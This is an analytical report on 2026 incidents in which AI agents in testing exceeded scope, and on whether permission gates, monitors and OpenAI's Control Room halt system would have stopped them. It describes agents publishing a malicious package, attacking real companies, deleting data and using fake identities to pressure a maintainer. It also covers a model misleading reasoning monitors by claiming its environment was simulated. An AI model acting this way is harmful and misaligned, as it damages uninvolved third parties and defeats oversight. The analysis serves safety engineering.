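In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four incidents during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve hidden information. The models had permission to attack a fictional target. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. The instructions also didn't say which systems were in scope.

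- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model went on to enter a real security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, in four separate runs. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into accounts belonging to unrelated third parties, and stopped when it realised they were real.
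- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it tried to abandon its task and couldn't.

A grant limited to the exercise's own machines would probably have prevented the first, third and fourth incidents, because the gate would have refused connections to anything else, regardless of the model's assumptions about its surroundings. The proposal lets an agent refuse at any time but never exceed its grant. The Opus 4.6 case exposes a gap in this rule, which is that the surrounding system must also accept some way for the agent to stop.

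The Opus 4.7 incident is a harder case for central issuance, because a grant that identified the target by name would have matched the real company. Only an issuer that looked up who owned the system would have noticed the mistake. Better information might also have been enough to stop the model without a gate. When Anthropic reran parts of the exercise with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

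A second gate might also have failed in all four entries. The isolated environment was already supposed to be a gate, and it failed. The same outside partner built all four exercises, so it could have built a second gate with the same fault, or left it out because it believed the network was sealed. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports a similar case at OpenAI, whose models also had internet access by mistake and broke into a real website that shared a fictional company's name. The testing firm was Irregular, which Anthropic also names as its partner in the first three incidents it disclosed. These incidents look more like one common-cause failure than several independent ones. An issuer could have caught the mistaken internet access by trying to reach an outside address from inside the environment and refusing to start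 the exercise if the attempt succeeded.

The models' own judgment was an unreliable substitute. Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic edited the evidence to make it clearer that the model was on the real internet, it acknowledged possible harm more often but continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model stopped by itself in the original incident but continued the attack in most reruns. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, versus roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

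Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the three main incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught them, and the auto mode classifier would have blocked two of the three. But monitors that read the model's reasoning after a run missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they relied on the model's claims that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. This is the clearest evidence in these reports that an issuer shouldn't rely on the agent's own account of the state of the world.

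### Nineteen actions with internet access

AISI's *Incident Report* covers a cybersecurity exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models in July 2026. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

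Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%). The runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left behind accounts and public messages that later agents found and used.

A gate that enforced AISI's policy would have let this traffic through, because the policy allowed open internet access. AISI had accepted that risk with earlier models and says it didn't revisit the decision quickly enough. A policy that let agents download from listed sites but not post anything would probably have stopped most of the 19 actions.

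In some runs, faulty instructions made matters worse by leading the agent to believe it could solve the exercise only by exceeding its intended scope. A gate would have left that agent stuck, wasting the run but sparing the maintainer. In other runs, the agent had everything it needed for a permitted solution and exceeded its scope anyway.

### The Medicare statistics portal

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, says the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then retrieved public and non-public data from the Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI later told the government that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files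 and created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records.

Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) points out that the portal exists to let anyone download health statistics. An issuer with a list of suitable websites would very likely have approved it for this task. The government was responsible for enforcing the boundary between the site's public and internal parts, and that boundary had a flaw that an issuer at OpenAI would have had no reason to know about.

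A grant that allowed the agent only to download published reports might have constrained it, if the gate could distinguish ordinary downloads from other requests. A gate that kept a record of earlier requests might also have paused the agent after its failed attempt at the first agency.

In October 2026, OpenAI also reported that agents had treated routine instructions as permission they had not been given.

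### What a grant would have stopped

None of these agents needed a grant for each action, so strictly speaking all four properties of the railway pattern were missing in every incident. For each incident, the table lists the missing property that mattered most.

| Incident | Missing property | Outcome with a grant system | Reason | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | A required grant | Stopped by a gate | The freeze was a simple rule covering every change | High |
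| Mythos 5 | Limits on the target | Stopped by a gate | PyPI wasn't part of the exercise | Moderate; the gate might have shared the setup fault |
| Internal research model | Limits on the target | Stopped by a gate | The accounts belonged to outsiders | Moderate, for the same reason |
| Early Opus 4.6 | Stopping as the default | Stopped by a gate | The systems lay outside the exercise | Uncertain; Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment |
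| Opus 4.7 | An independent check | Stopped only by an independent state check | The real company's name matched the fictional target's | Uncertain; a grant listing exact machines would have been enough |
| AISI's 19 actions | Limits on the action | Not stopped; the policy was wrong | AISI had allowed open internet access | High, for the policy then in force |
| Medicare portal | Limits on the action | Not stopped; the boundary was wrong | The site was a proper source, with an unknown flaw | Uncertain; a narrower grant might have worked |

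A plain gate with a fixed list of targets would have handled four of the seven incidents, and only one clearly needed an issuer that checks the world for itself. On this evidence, that independent check, the most distinctive and demanding part of the railway pattern, adds less than ordinary limits on where an agent may act. But most of these agents were attacking or probing systems, where the main question is whether they have the right target. The check matters far more when an agent might delete volume 23 just after an engineer attaches it, and an accident like that is much less likely to make the news.

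### What developers changed

AISI is adding finer network controls to its cybersecurity exercises and now requires staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. It is also adding monitoring that can block an action during a run. In July, its security team noticed unusual traffic three days after the behaviour began, and only through general monitoring. The team ended every run within an hour of noticing it.

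Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) appeared a month after the company's first disclosures. Anthropic has since hardened its test environments and set requirements for outside partners that run unreleased models without cybersecurity safeguards. Its pre-release tests now include a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution. METR, an independent research group, is investigating all four incidents.

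*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused internal access to a long-running model earlier in the year because the model had taken unwanted actions. OpenAI restored limited access after adding new evaluations and monitoring that covers an agent's whole course of action.

#### OpenAI's central halt system

OpenAI had trouble stopping an agent that reached the internet from a training environment on 20 September 2026. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that an alert sounded about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query and that a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic stop failed, and staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

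In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out its safeguards for research, internal use and public release. Training now runs without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitors detect that the model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A central system called Control Room halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) describes how it works:

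1. A monitoring model examines the reasoning and actions of the model in training. Depending on the risk, it raises an alert or pauses the job.
2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room.
3. The next time the job asks the model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job may continue. If Control Room has marked it as stopped, the software refuses.

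The stop can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores recent approvals for a short time, so each approval works much like a brief lease. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate. OpenAI's *Control Room* also explains that if the service breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses every request until the service returns. This default means one fault could halt all of OpenAI's frontier research, but a research job can usually wait.

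Control Room is separate from the agent and fails closed, as a railway issuer should. However, it controls whether a whole job may continue, not whether the next action is acceptable, so it is closer to an emergency stop than to a movement authority. An agent that takes two actions a second could take 1,440 in the 12 minutes before an alert like the one in September, and another 70 in the 35 seconds after a halt order. A faster halt would reduce only the 70, whereas a gate with the right rule would block the first forbidden action.

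Because the monitor reads the model's reasoning, it could also be open to the kind of persuasion that misled Anthropic's.

### How selective disclosure limits the evidence

Developers found most of these incidents by searching their own records, and they chose what to search for and what to publish. Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 runs and reported three incidents, but the review missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or worse severity. That finding does not cover incidents it judged milder.

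The published numbers also can't be combined into a single rate. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 of those it reviewed, while AISI found unsanctioned actions in about one run in 12. AISI's agents all had internet access, whereas Anthropic's total includes every run in which a model could have obtained it, and most of those models may never have been online.

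Early accounts can also change. In July, Anthropic said its models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. By September, it had concluded that it should not have made such strong claims based only on the models' stated beliefs. Anyone classifying the incidents in July would have attributed them almost entirely to bad configuration.

OpenAI took longer to disclose the Medicare breach. Information Age reports that OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August but emailed the responsible agency only on 10 September, nearly twelve weeks after the breach. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, covers the government's anger at the delay. The prime minister said the agent had written files to an internal server. Novaknown noted that OpenAI's published account didn't corroborate this, yet OpenAI's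 email to the agency had already mentioned a test file.

Outsiders sometimes report incidents that the developer has not reported. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes a report by the research group Transluce that agents apparently linked to OpenAI had tried to break into a US Education Department website. OpenAI had not confirmed the report, and the department found no sign that the attempt had affected its systems.

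The seven incidents in the table can't show what share of incidents a gate would prevent. Developers that search hardest for incidents will tend to report the most, so a company with no published incidents isn't necessarily safer. There are also few published cases where a permission system refused an action and nothing happened. Few cases come from ordinary businesses, which have little reason to publicize mistakes such as an agent deleting the wrong disk.

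*The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) describes OpenAI's incident reporting as beginning with a company-led effort. Lehane also supports a legal duty to notify affected parties promptly when a model in development or testing gets past another organisation's security controls and materially accesses, alters or destroys its protected systems or confidential information. That duty would probably have covered the Medicare breach, but it would not have covered the Replit incident, because a customer was already using the agent and the agent destroyed data it had access to from the start.
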